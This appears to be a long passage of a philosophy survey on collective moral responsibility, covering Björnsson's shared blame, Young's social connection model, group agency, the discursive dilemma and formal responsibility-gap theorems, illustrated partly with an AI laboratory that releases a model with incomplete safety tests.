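According to the second formula, a group is to blame for something morally bad if the members' failure to care as morality can demand explains it in a normal way. When all three adults are unwilling to row out, the twelve children drift away because the adults care too little about them, but when the boat looks leaky, the children drift away because rowing out seems too dangerous.

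"In a normal way" excludes luck here too. *Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) describes a doctor who, through no fault of her own, has the wrong advice for a former patient in great pain. If she cared enough, she would walk to his ward to deliver it and miss his phone call, which a colleague would answer, giving him the right advice. Instead, she stays at her desk, takes the call and gives him the wrong advice. More care would have spared him the pain, but only by a fluke, so she is not to blame for his pain.

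### What each member answers for

Each of the three unwilling adults is individually to blame for her own indifference, and perhaps for not thinking about how to save the other children, but not for the fact that twelve children were left in the water. She is still one of the people together to blame for that, because her failure to care is part of the reason it happened. If someone accuses the three of them, she can't reply that it has nothing to do with her.

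One adult's failure to care can be part of the reason the children drifted away, even though she could not have prevented it. The explanation is that the adults, taken together, did not care. It does not hold for any one adult separately, since the other two would have left the children anyway.

People can share blame without having acted together or even known about one another. Björnsson describes three women, Alice, Bertha and Claudia, who live around a lake and have just learned that the solvent they use on their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the women stop using it. If each woman stopped only because she did not want to do harm herself, they would save the fish without any joint project. If each carried on because she was too lazy to stop, they would be to blame for the fish's death, even if each thought she was the only polluter. Kutz's complicity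 principle would not cover these women, because none of them intends to take part in anything with the others.

In another version, each woman knows that the other two will never stop, and that if she alone stopped, the sudden change would kill the fish slightly sooner. None of them has a good reason to stop, and each may even have a reason to continue. Björnsson still thinks they can be to blame together for the fish's death, because if they had all cared, each would have known that the others were likely to help. He adds that when people could achieve something important by knowing of each other's goodwill, each has some duty to signal her own, by making an offer or taking a modest first step. Each woman's best excuse is that the others would not have joined her, but this is partly because she, like them, gave no such signal.

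A group can be blameworthy even if some of its members are not at fault. "The fish died because the residents did not care enough" can mean that each resident cared too little, or that there was too little concern among them as a whole. On the second reading, a resident who cared can belong to the group without sharing its fault. This seems the right way to treat Schmid's passenger who begged for help, and it does not require plural awareness.

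### Forming a group, reasoning as "we" and being ready

Other philosophers also explain a group's duties by what its members owe, but ask for something more definite than care. Collins, who denies that groups without a decision procedure can have duties, proposed in 2013 that each member has a duty to take steps towards organising the group so that it can take on the task. The adults on the beach would meet this *collectivisation duty* by calling to one another and agreeing who would row.

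The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks members should reason as "we". Each should look for the best solution to a problem that none of them can solve alone, then work out her part in it. Blomberg and Petersson (2020) defend a similar idea with a case in which Alessandro and Olivier can save two children only by acting together. If each man could ask only "what ought I to do?", neither could reason from what they can do together. Sean Aas proposes that each member should be ready to do her part if she is sure enough that the others will do theirs.

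All three proposals work in the original beach case, where the adults would save the children if they did as these philosophers ask. Björnsson has two counterexamples. In the first, each adult would see immediately that the other two were not interested, and that any serious attempt to persuade them would put her own child at risk. He thinks no adult then has a duty to organise the others, to reason about a joint rescue or to be ready for one. But the three still ought to save all the children, because they could do it if they wanted to.

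The second counterexample is a small ferry that would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways at the same time. They are all sitting quietly after a hard day's work. They ought not to capsize the ferry, and they will meet this duty without thinking about it. It is enough that they care about staying afloat, and it would be absurd to require them to first form an organisation, reason about how the group can avoid capsizing the ferry or prepare to prevent it.

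The ferry case is a problem for all three proposals. Schwenkenbecher, however, limits hers to problems that one person cannot solve, and could reply that quiet passengers don't yet have a problem. The first counterexample works less well against Aas. Organising unwilling people takes time that a parent doesn't have, but being ready to help if they change their minds requires no sacrifice from her. Björnsson himself notes that in one place Aas suggests this readiness may be no more than good character, which would bring it close to caring.

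Collins could accept what Björnsson says about each adult in the first counterexample but deny that the three of them have a duty as a group. Replying to critics, she defends the claim in *Group Duties* that anything with a duty must be able to make decisions that respond to duties. She thinks this best explains why adults have duties while dogs and babies don't. If strangers rescue a swimmer, each stranger's own beliefs and wishes explain what he did. The group has no beliefs that could add to this explanation. Olle Blomberg had suggested that each stranger could deliberate from the group's point of view. Collins answers that she could also deliberate from her dog's point of view about what the dog ought to do, but this would not give the dog any duties.

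Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, argues that Collins's requirement is either too strong or too weak. A poor woman who finds a stranger's wallet and never considers keeping it fulfils a duty without consciously deciding to, so requiring conscious decisions is too strong. But if unconscious decisions count, then strangers who form a human chain to reach a swimmer, each responding to his neighbours, seem to make them as a group. Björnsson proposes that only individuals have basic duties, and that groups like these have duties derived from them. On the beach cases, he and Collins then disagree about little except whether to call what is derived a duty.

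In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher makes a more practical objection to Collins. She describes a trail ride on which her friend Jane fell badly and the other two riders stopped. She thinks we should first ask what people in such a situation can know, and only then what type of group they form. Collins replies that we can't ask what the agents know until we have settled who the agents are. An individualist can settle that easily, because only the individual people are agents, and this gives Schwenkenbecher's questions about knowledge more weight.

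### Is the account still individualist?

Björnsson's account still places all responsibility on individual people, because the three adults are to blame only together, as "they", and they are to blame because each of them failed to care. He believes that some corporations are agents, but his account of the beach does not depend on this. It would not satisfy Lewis or Narveson, who allow each person only her own share, because the blame for the twelve children is not a sum of smaller individual shares.

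By contrast, Knudsen (2023) holds in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* that strangers who respond to one another's movements as they stop an assault can have abilities as a group that none of them has alone, and that these abilities make the group itself responsible in one limited way. This goes beyond individualism because we thank or resent the group itself. Björnsson's account requires none of this, so it can cover ferry passengers who sit and ignore each other.

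The drawback is that we can conclude less from Björnsson's formulas about what a particular person should do. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, Collins warns against inferring a duty that each person has from a duty that people have jointly. A wall may be ten metres tall although none of its bricks is. Björnsson would agree, since his cases depend on this difference. But we usually want to know who should apologise, pay or help afterwards, and we can't work that out just from knowing that someone is among the people jointly to blame.

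### Blame for attitudes, and other people's excuses

Another worry is that the account replaces blame for outcomes with blame for attitudes. If a passing ship had picked up the twelve children, the three racists would have been just as indifferent, and each would have been just as much to blame for that indifference. Björnsson can reply that there would then have been no abandoned children for them to share the blame for. So the outcome affects only the shared part of the blame. Someone who thinks each adult should feel personally guilty about the twelve children, not just about her own callousness, will find this reply inadequate.

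A member's share in the blame depends on other people's excuses, which may also seem unfair. The racist has the same attitude and options whether the other two are racists or have misleading evidence about the boat, yet she shares blame for the outcome only in the first case. Björnsson explains this by saying that we blame people for bad things that happen because of their faults, and only in the first case are faults the reason for the failure. That is not absurd in itself, since careless drivers who hit nobody also escape blame for a death they might easily have caused.

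But suppose that, in the laboratory example, someone had shown B, C and D a forged report that all the tests were complete, while A knew the truth and voted yes anyway. The other three had enough votes without him. This case has the same pattern as the one with one racist and two misled parents, so Björnsson's account seems to imply that A is to blame only for his carelessness, not for the release. Braham and van Hees would hold him responsible for the release, because his vote was a cause on the NESS test and he could have voted no. Their answer seems better, since A helped to carry a motion that he knew was reckless.

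The same test makes each unwilling adult on the beach a cause, because any two refusals are enough to keep the boat ashore. By this test, we could therefore blame the racist individually for the outcome in both cases. An individualist who accepts this needs shared blame less than Björnsson supposes. She still needs it for cases like the polluters who would only hasten the fish's death by stopping alone, because none of them had a reasonable alternative that would have helped.

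### Could the engineers have halted the release?

Suppose that after the committee's vote the laboratory's model still needed some weeks of work, which any 150 of the 200 engineers could have finished. Then 51 of them could have halted the release by refusing to continue until someone had run the missing tests. None of the engineers tried this, though staff at technology companies have occasionally refused work together.

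An engineer who refused alone would have risked her job and changed nothing, so even a caring engineer might reasonably have kept working. But she could have told her colleagues that she would refuse if 50 others did. Making that offer would have been much less risky than refusing alone, and it would be harder for the company to dismiss a quarter of its engineers than one. If enough engineers knew about the tests, and if such offers would have led 51 of them to refuse, then the engineers as a group ought to have halted the release. If they failed because they did not care enough, they are to blame for it together. If the company could easily have hired other people to finish the work, their care would not have ensured a halt, and at most they had a duty to try.

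Whether the engineers share blame depends heavily on what they knew. If 60 of them knew that a third of the tests were missing, those 60 could have stopped the work on their own, because only 140 would have been left. If only 40 knew, and the rest had no reason to ask, 160 would have carried on in good faith. The 40 would then be like the racist beside two misled parents, and on Björnsson's account they would not share blame for the release. But this excuses them only if they had no safe way to tell the others. If a message to the other 160 would have brought in eleven more, those colleagues were ignorant partly because the 40 kept quiet.

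An engineer who knew about the problem and said nothing is therefore to blame for her silence, however many others were silent too. She also shares the blame for the release if it went ahead because too many of the engineers did not care. The group who share blame in this way is narrower than the one covered by Kutz's complicity principle, since it can exclude engineers who had no reason to suspect a problem. Their blame does not reduce the committee's, whose four yes-voters could have prevented the release much more easily by voting no.

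Whether the engineers' failure to strike helps explain the early release is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who asks why the company released the model early will hear about the committee first, and may never hear that the engineers didn't strike. Björnsson requires a normal and significant explanation, but gives no exact rule for when an omission is significant enough. The engineers' silence is a natural part of the explanation if engineers at the company often object to decisions and managers listen, but it is harder to say that the release happened because of them if nobody there has ever refused anything.

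The account can also apply to people at rival companies, who share no project. If all three companies shortened their tests because people at each cared too little about the danger, those people may be to blame together for the acceleration, just as the three women are for the fish. But we would first have to know whether the companies would have run the full tests if people at all three had cared enough, and whether any of those people had a good excuse, such as that their company could not have survived a delay.

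## Duties to change a process without blame for its results

The remaining individualist account starts from what people should do now. Iris Marion Young, whose work on sweatshops Collins draws on, asked what people owe when a harm comes from many of them acting within accepted rules. Her fullest answer, in *Responsibility for Justice* (published posthumously in 2011), is that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a duty to help change it, even those who have no reason to feel guilty about its results. She called this the *social connection model* of responsibility.

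### Sandy's search for a flat

Young's main example in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) is Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums. She works in a suburban shopping mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat nearer to her job. The few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. She can't pay it and may become homeless.

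No one in this story clearly wronged Sandy. A rental agent went out of his way to help her. Her old landlord sold a building he was entitled to sell, and the developer was responding to young professionals who wanted to live near the city centre. But Young denies that Sandy was merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, because a housing market of this kind will predictably leave some people without a decent home.

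Young calls such cases *structural injustice*. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she says it exists when the combined actions of many people within institutions systematically threaten large groups with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or plentiful resources.

An industry that tests its products too little does not obviously meet this definition. It exposes the public to danger while some people get rich, but being in danger is not the same as being dominated or deprived. Someone who applies Young's model to the example laboratory could argue that companies dominate people when they expose them to a serious danger without giving them a say. Or they could argue that her reasoning also applies to other kinds of harm, because it depends mostly on how the harm comes about. The second argument is probably easier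 to defend.

### The liability model

Young contrasts her model with the liability model, which covers both blame and having to pay. Under the liability model, we look for someone whose voluntary and informed action caused the harm. Young keeps this model for identifiable wrongs. Factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers are guilty of a crime, and a landlord who discriminates against tenants deserves blame. But she thinks the model is not enough for structural injustice. Her own model differs from it in five ways.

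Young thinks that when many people contribute to a harm, finding one of them guilty should not clear the others, as it usually does with suspects. In one supply chain she describes, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories, and some of these passed work on to people sewing at home. Punishing a factory manager for breaking labour law would not clear the companies further up the chain or the shoppers.

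The liability model also treats a wrong as a departure from a normal and acceptable state. Young wants to question whether the normal state is acceptable. If AI companies normally release models with some of the tests missing, she would ask whether they should release them that way, not only which company missed more tests than usual.

Blame usually concerns something that has ended, such as an oil spill. Structural injustice continues, so Young is more interested in what people do next. She observes that when one sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere, which is why campaigners rarely ask for closures. She still wants to study the past, but to learn how the process works rather than to find culprits.

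On Young's model, each participant is personally responsible for the outcome, but only in part, and nobody can isolate her part, so there is no point in calculating shares of the kind that Braham and van Hees propose. People can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. A shopper who stops buying sweatshop clothes on her own will not change anyone's working conditions, so she has to persuade other people and help to organise them. The garment workers also share the responsibility, since they have the strongest interest in change and know things about the factories that outsiders don't, though they often need outside support to organise safely.

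Because the model involves no blame for the outcome, it can apply to many people without being harsh. Kutz's complicity principle seemed unfair to the laboratory's accountant, who had nothing to do with the release. It is less unfair to ask her to support a staff request for better testing.

### Is a second model necessary?

Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, argue that the liability model can already account for most of these duties. Young thought the model would excuse too many people because she assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller or absent without them. The NESS test does not require this. Barry and Ferracioli would hold people liable for the burdens of reform if they help to sustain unjust rules and could, without great sacrifice, find out about better ones and act on what they learn. They also think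 someone may have wronged Sandy. Politicians decided how much to spend on social housing and whether investors could leave properties empty, and some of them decided badly.

Their point about causation is good, but causing a harm on the NESS test doesn't make someone's conduct wrong. A young professional who buys a flat in the city centre, for example, seems to have done nothing wrong. If she still has to help fix the housing market, her duty is much like the one Young describes.

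Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder for them to work together. Barry and Ferracioli reply that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed large companies such as Nike. This is some evidence against Young, but the shoppers who joined the campaign were not its main targets, and it may be easier to recruit people by blaming someone else.

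### Four grounds for doing more or less

Most people take part in many unjust processes and could not work to change them all. Young's model therefore needs some way to decide how much each person should do. In the book she gives four grounds, which McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, summarises:

- *Power* is a person's capacity to change the process. People who can't respond to every injustice should concentrate on those they can influence most.
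- *Privilege* is how much she benefits from the process. Young expects more of people who benefit because they can adapt to change without serious hardship.
- *Interest* is how far the injustice affects her or matters to her. Those it harms have the strongest interest in ending it.
- *Collective ability* is her access to an organisation that could make a difference. Students, for example, can press their university to buy Fair Trade clothes.

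In the laboratory example, the chief executive has the most power. She can ask the board to require complete testing, publish a list of the tests the company has run and support rules that would bind its rivals too. She is privileged, since she could lose a year's bonus without hardship, and she has collective ability because she knows the heads of other companies. But she may have an interest in resisting change if early releases are good for business. Young remarks that the people with the most power over a structure often have the most to gain from keeping it, and concludes that people with less power have to put pressure on them.

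McKeown thinks this leaves out powerful organisations that could end an injustice but actively keep it going because they profit from it, as when clothing companies lobby for weak regulation. She adds that we then also have to consider the individuals inside those organisations. If the laboratory's chief executive lobbied against testing rules she knew were necessary, she would be to blame for the lobbying, in addition to having a duty to join an effort to improve testing.

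A senior researcher at the laboratory doesn't have the authority to decide when to release a model. She has more privilege than power, like the affluent home buyers in Young's housing example. If other companies would hire her, she can speak openly at less risk than most of her colleagues. She probably also knows researchers at the rival companies, and could work with them on a testing standard that all three companies might accept.

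A junior engineer has little power, and may have debts or a visa that depends on his job. But he may see which tests his team skips, and he has 199 fellow engineers. He might do enough by signing a joint letter or helping the senior researcher describe what goes wrong in practice. It would be unreasonable to expect him to lead a campaign.

These judgments seem sensible, but Young bases the duty itself on taking part in the process, not on being able to help. A retired regulator with no connection to the AI industry would therefore have no such duty, even if she could easily write an excellent testing standard. This is odd, given how much weight Young puts on power when she decides what participants should do. Taking part in the process may be only one source of forward-looking responsibility.

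### Can anyone breach such a duty?

Young distinguishes responsibilities from duties in a narrow sense, which require particular actions. A responsibility requires a person to aim at an outcome but lets her choose the means. Critics object that this is too vague. The junior engineer can decide how to help and which of many injustices to work on, so he can always claim to be busy with another one. If testing stays poor, that doesn't prove he failed, since the outcome depends on many other people.

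McKeown replies that Young's approach reflects how complicated the world is. People often can't trace where a bad outcome came from, and their actions may combine with other people's to produce results nobody intended. We can still ask them to contribute less to harmful structures and to work with others on improving them. This explains well why Young gives no exact rules, but we still can't tell from it when someone has done too little.

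Belić and Božac make the duty more definite in *Structural Injustice, Shared Obligations, and Global Civil Society*. They argue that individuals have a duty to support civil society organisations because these organisations set shared goals and act on them. People are then not entirely free to decide whether to join in. Suppose engineers from several AI companies had formed an association to draft a common testing standard. The junior engineer would need a reason to ignore it, such as a risk to his job. If no such association exists, someone has to start one. This responsibility to organise resembles the collectivisation duty that Collins proposed, and *A Third Aspect of Individual Responsibility for Justice* (2015) argues that Young neglected it.

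Even without these additions, someone can clearly breach a vague duty. We may not know whether two hours a month is enough, but an engineer who has done nothing about any injustice for ten years, despite many easy opportunities, has plainly done too little.

### Nussbaum's objection

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, objected that someone who keeps putting off such a responsibility must at some point be to blame for the delay. According to Risse's review of the book (2011), Young thought people could be criticised for doing too little or doing something useless, but she did not want to call this blame.

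Barry and Ferracioli imagine the same executives and consumers twenty years later, after they have done nothing and millions of workers have suffered. If Young would disregard this failure, people who ignored a weighty reason to act would have no more reason to make amends than they had at the start. A country that wasted its money on weapons could leave the cost of reform to more careful countries because those countries can now afford it. People who expect their failures to be disregarded also have less incentive to act today. If Young would instead count the failure against them, Barry and Ferracioli argue, her model becomes much more like the liability model.

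*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this responsibility as political rather than moral or legal, so one possible reply is that neglecting it doesn't deserve moral blame. But people would have little reason to take it seriously if nobody could morally complain when they ignored it.

A better reply is to accept Nussbaum's point and distinguish blame for neglecting the duty from blame for the problem that gave rise to it. Young compares this responsibility to those that come with a social role, such as a teacher's. A teacher who takes over a class of ten-year-olds who can't read is not to blame for that, but she is to blame if she ignores the problem for a year. Similarly, an engineer may be to blame for neglecting his duty to help improve testing, even though he was never to blame for the poor testing. As Barry and Ferracioli say, this brings the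 two models closer together. The models still differ because, on Young's, people can acquire the duty without having been at fault.

It is less clear who is to blame for the harm that continues while people neglect the duty. One engineer's help would probably have made no difference. But on Björnsson's account, if the harm continued because too few people cared, those who did not care may together be to blame for it.

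### The release

We can't use Young's model to decide who is to blame for the laboratory's release, how much blame each person deserves or who should compensate anyone it harms. She would use the liability model to answer these questions. A widely shared duty to improve testing does not excuse the four who voted yes.

People may still use the model as an excuse. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that the model leads us to play down the American people's culpability for voting to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. The laboratory's committee could similarly describe its vote as a product of the system and propose a working group on industry standards.

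Young's account of liability makes it too easy to excuse the four people who voted yes. If liability requires a departure from normal practice, and every company releases models with tests missing, they did nothing unusual. But we should not excuse a careless general because other generals are careless too, and for the same reason normal practice should not settle who is to blame here.

The model can add a reason for people to act even if they did nothing wrong. E, for example, could ask the board to bar releases until testing is complete. She should do this even if A, who has more to make up for, refuses to help.

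## Whether responsibility goes missing unless the organisation is an agent

Under the individualist accounts, someone is to blame for most of what happened at the example laboratory. Defenders of group agents think that in other cases these accounts will leave nobody to blame. They argue that every member of an organisation may have a good excuse even when the result calls for blame. If so, the organisation itself must be to blame.

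### The argument from a missing culprit

The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and its rules for reaching decisions turn what its employees do into acts of the company, done for the company's own reasons. David Copp argued that such an organisation can be at fault even when none of its members is. Philip Pettit, partly in joint work with Christian List, used the way groups combine their members' judgments to explain how this could happen.

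One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found the ferry company had very bad safety standards, and that a commentator wrote of a "disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Yet no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. The law required an individual culprit and did not count the company as one, so it treated the deaths almost as if a natural disaster had caused them.

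List thinks anything can bear responsibility if it meets three conditions. It must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, have the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and control what it chooses. Rocks and most animals fail the first condition. He argues that a well-organised company can meet all three, so there may have been a culprit in the ferry case after all.

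But List warns against inferring from a gap in responsibility that a group is an agent. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. Nobody is to blame, and the crowd is too unorganised to be an agent. It may simply be an unfortunate fact about morality that some harms have no culprit. List also credits the philosopher Hein Duijf with the point that anyone who claims to have found a gap is relying on some theory of when individuals are responsible, and the gap may only show that the theory is too lenient.

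That seems a fair description of the ferry case. If the company was sloppy from top to bottom, many of its people were careless. No one person was careless enough to be held legally responsible for almost 200 deaths. This leaves a moral gap only if individual shares of blame must add up to the size of the harm, and Zimmerman denies that they must. The argument for group agents needs a case in which the members did nothing wrong.

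### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the laboratory replaces its release committee with a panel of three people, F, G and H. The panel's rules allow it to release a model only if the tests are adequate and delay would be costly. The members vote on each condition, and the panel releases the model if both get a majority.

| | Are the tests adequate? | Would delay be costly? | Should the panel release? |
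|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G | Yes | No | No |
| H | No | Yes | No |
| Majority view | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by 2 votes to 1, so the panel releases the model, although two of its three members think it should not. Pettit named this pattern the *discursive dilemma*, and legal theorists had already described something similar in courts with several judges. If the majority settled all three questions, the panel would hold that both conditions are met and that it should not release, which contradicts its own rule. To be consistent, it has to reject the majority's view on at least one question. Pettit and List conclude that a group that reasons consistently can reach judgments its members do not share, and they take this as a sign that the group is an agent in its own right.

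We can still blame F in this version, because she wanted the release. Adding a third condition gives us a case in which no member wanted it. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a hiring committee that votes on three criteria, and we can adapt their case to the panel. Suppose the company must also be able to withdraw the model quickly if something goes wrong. F now thinks the tests are inadequate, G thinks delay would do little harm, and H doubts that the company could withdraw the model. Each accepts the other two conditions. All three conditions therefore pass by 2 votes to 1, and the panel releases a model that every member thinks it should hold back.

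If the model then harms people, each member can truthfully say that she was against releasing it and that she gave her honest opinion on every question. Pettit concludes that no member is responsible in such a case. He warns that if we refuse to hold the group responsible either, "the door will open to abuses".

### What the members could have done

Velasquez, Kirk Ludwig and Seumas Miller all deny that we need group agents to make sense of such cases. An individualist can point out that the members could have voted differently. Each condition passed by a single vote, so any of the three could have stopped the release by changing one yes to a no. F opposed the release, but two of her votes helped to carry it.

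But she would have had to misstate her opinion to change a vote. Pettit assumes that members should not do this, and on a safety panel he has a point. If an engineer falsely reports a test failure because she dislikes the release date, nobody can rely on her reports again.

Members also have honest ways to object. Once someone had counted the votes, all three could see that the rule required a release that none of them supported. Any of them could have said so and asked for a final vote, or told the board. If the rules didn't allow members to reconsider, we should ask whether the people who wrote the rules are responsible. Legal theorists have discussed this problem since at least the early 1990s, so we can reasonably expect someone who designs a voting rule for dangerous products to have checked for it.

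We can rule out these options by changing the case again so that the members sent in their votes separately, a clerk added them up, and whoever wrote the rule had taken good advice. Everyone then has a proper excuse, and an individualist can accept that nobody is to blame, as in List's stampede. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the release came out of deliberation and the stampede did not. But the changed case is very different from the ferry company's, and from that of the laboratory's actual committee, whose members knew that a third of the tests were missing.

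### When voting procedures leave gaps

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove which procedures can leave a gap in responsibility. Their results appear to contradict each other only because they define responsibility differently.

In a 2011 paper on the discursive dilemma, Braham and van Hees hold a member responsible if her vote was a cause on the NESS test and she had an option that was less likely to make her a cause. Voting no on every condition was such an option for F, G and H, so all three are responsible for the release, as long as insincere votes are permissible. If such votes are impermissible, there is a gap in responsibility, which Braham and van Hees call a normative void because a moral rule creates it. They also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone has a justified but false belief that rules out what is really going on. They expect both kinds of void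 to be unusual in committees.

Braham and van Hees later became less confident about cases outside committees. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they imagine two friends who have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends go to different ones. Neither had an option that was less likely to end in a missed meeting, so neither is responsible for it. Similar failures to coordinate can do serious harm, and they cite an argument that one such failure helps to keep Indian sharecroppers poor.

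The main result of that paper concerns *fragmentation*, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In the paper's example, a committee has to hire one of three economists. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chairman breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to produce the tie and could have voted for Charlie, so she is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist. But she is not responsible for the hiring of a man, since her vote was the best way to avoid that. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the choice of field. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result.

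Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes never produces gaps or fragmentation, it has a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do. Without a dictator, such a procedure can avoid gaps only if it sometimes makes different members responsible for different features of the outcome.

Fragmentation of responsibility is often acceptable, and in the hiring case it seems right. But Braham and van Hees worry that fragmentation makes it hard for outsiders to tell who answers for what, and that it can separate people's responsibility from their values. For example, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 American presidential election could have voted for Al Gore. On this account they are responsible for the victory of George W. Bush, the candidate most of them liked least.

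The theorem also has limits. It treats every combination of outcomes as a feature, including many that nobody cares about. It shows only that a gap or fragmentation could occur under a procedure, and either may be very unlikely in practice. And it does not apply to a choice between two outcomes. If five people vote on whether to release a model, and each thinks her vote might matter, everyone who votes yes is responsible for a release, and there is no gap, fragmentation or dictator.

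Duijf and Van De Putte study procedures in which members vote on criteria, as the panel does. They assume that members may vote insincerely and know the rules, but don't know how the others will vote. One way of voting is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision whenever the other would, and sometimes when the other would not. A member is responsible for the decision if another way of voting was better in this sense. On the three-condition panel, voting no on every condition is better for avoiding a release than any other way of voting, and the panel can't release a model unless somebody votes yes on something. On their account, then, someone is always responsible for a release. They prove the same for every procedure in which meeting a criterion always counts in the same direction.

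Gaps in responsibility can appear when a criterion sometimes counts for a decision and sometimes against it. In one example, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. They consider whether the policy will create serious inequality among farmers, whether it will produce a surplus of food, and whether society needs a surplus. The government will adopt the policy if there is no serious inequality and the answers to the other two questions match. All three experts say that there will be no inequality, that there will be a surplus and that society doesn't need one, so the government rejects the policy. Suppose the rejection is a mistake. An expert who had denied that there would be a surplus would have helped the policy if the others thought society didn't need one, but might have caused its rejection if they thought society did. No other way of voting was safely better, so none of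 the experts is responsible for the rejection.

A procedure with a middle verdict has the same problem. Suppose the laboratory's board grants a request for computing power if it meets three criteria, refuses it if it meets none, and otherwise postpones the decision. A vote that a criterion is met could lead to a postponement or prevent one, depending on the other votes. On Duijf and Van De Putte's definition, nobody is ever responsible for a postponement, even if the board postpones the safety team's request every year. This is hard to believe, because any director could have noticed the pattern and complained. Their definition covers only the votes in one decision and leaves out what people can do between decisions.

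### A guaranteed way to prevent the outcome

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a much stricter definition. They count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did.

They illustrate this with the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President has to authorise the launch, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one officer can't turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch alone. But suppose the country is under attack and the President wrongly decides not to respond. He could not have guaranteed a launch, since an officer might have refused to turn a key. This leaves a gap in responsibility, because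 neither he nor anyone else is responsible for the failure to launch.

In another of their examples, a university dean faces an unpopular yes-or-no decision. He can decide it himself or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by secret majority vote. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none of them can guarantee it. The dean is always responsible, even when he leaves the decision to the committee, because he could have settled it the other way himself.

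Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a point in the process if she can force either result from there. They prove that in a yes-or-no decision where people know what has already happened, a procedure has no gaps exactly when every path through it includes a point at which somebody is a dictator. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship because people's earlier choices may determine who gets that power. The dean's procedure qualifies because the dean has that power from the start.

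One half of the proof is easy. If someone could have forced either result, then whichever result occurs, she could have forced the other, so she is responsible.

For the other half, suppose that a procedure has no gaps but that some path through it never includes a dictator. At the first point on that path where anyone can force a result, suppose that Kim can force a yes. Kim can't also force a no, because she would then be a dictator. Nobody else can force a no either, because two people can't guarantee opposite results at the same time. From here Kim can insist on a yes, and the others may happen to act so that she never gains the power to force a no. The result is then a yes that nobody was ever in a position to prevent, which is a gap and contradicts the assumption that the procedure has none.

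The theorem has exceptions. If there are three possible outcomes, a procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator, for instance if one person can always block any one outcome but can't choose between the other two. The result also changes when people lack information. Naumov and Tao imagine that Alice holds out a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. He could have drawn the other, but he couldn't have known which was which, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible. They therefore hold a person responsible only if that person knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this condition, the procedures without gaps no longer exactly match the elected dictatorships.

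By this definition, nobody is responsible for the laboratory's release of the model, because no member of the original committee could have guaranteed that the model would not be released. The same would be true if the vote had been 3 to 2, even though any one of the yes-voters would then in fact have stopped the release by voting no.

### Taking turns and sharing control

Having people act one after another can reduce responsibility gaps, because those who act later know what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of a dance team of Ann, Bob and Charles. The competition requires a man and a woman from each team to appear in matching colours. If the three dancers choose their costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match, and nobody is responsible if they all turn up in different colours.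 If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, both men can match her and both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion* and regard it as a problem too, because each man can wait for the other or blame him afterwards.

Responsibility can go missing even when people decide in turn. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, the prisoner is executed, and he later proves to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might also have refused, and the governor could not save him once the board had refused. Under the guaranteed-strategy definition, neither is responsible for the execution.

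In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) deal with such cases by looking for someone who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If nobody on a conference committee reviewed a paper because the chair never assigned it, we should blame the chair for that. The board in the clemency case is in a similar position. If it had supported the prisoner, the governor could have saved him and would have been responsible for not doing so.

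There may also be nobody who is responsible for the absence of a responsible person, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a fixed number of people each act once, in a known order, the search for a responsible person always ends with somebody, after at most as many steps as there are people. This gives a formal version of Thompson's suggestion that we ask who designed the organisation, but it can only find people who took part in the process. A designer who left years ago would have to be included as the first to act.

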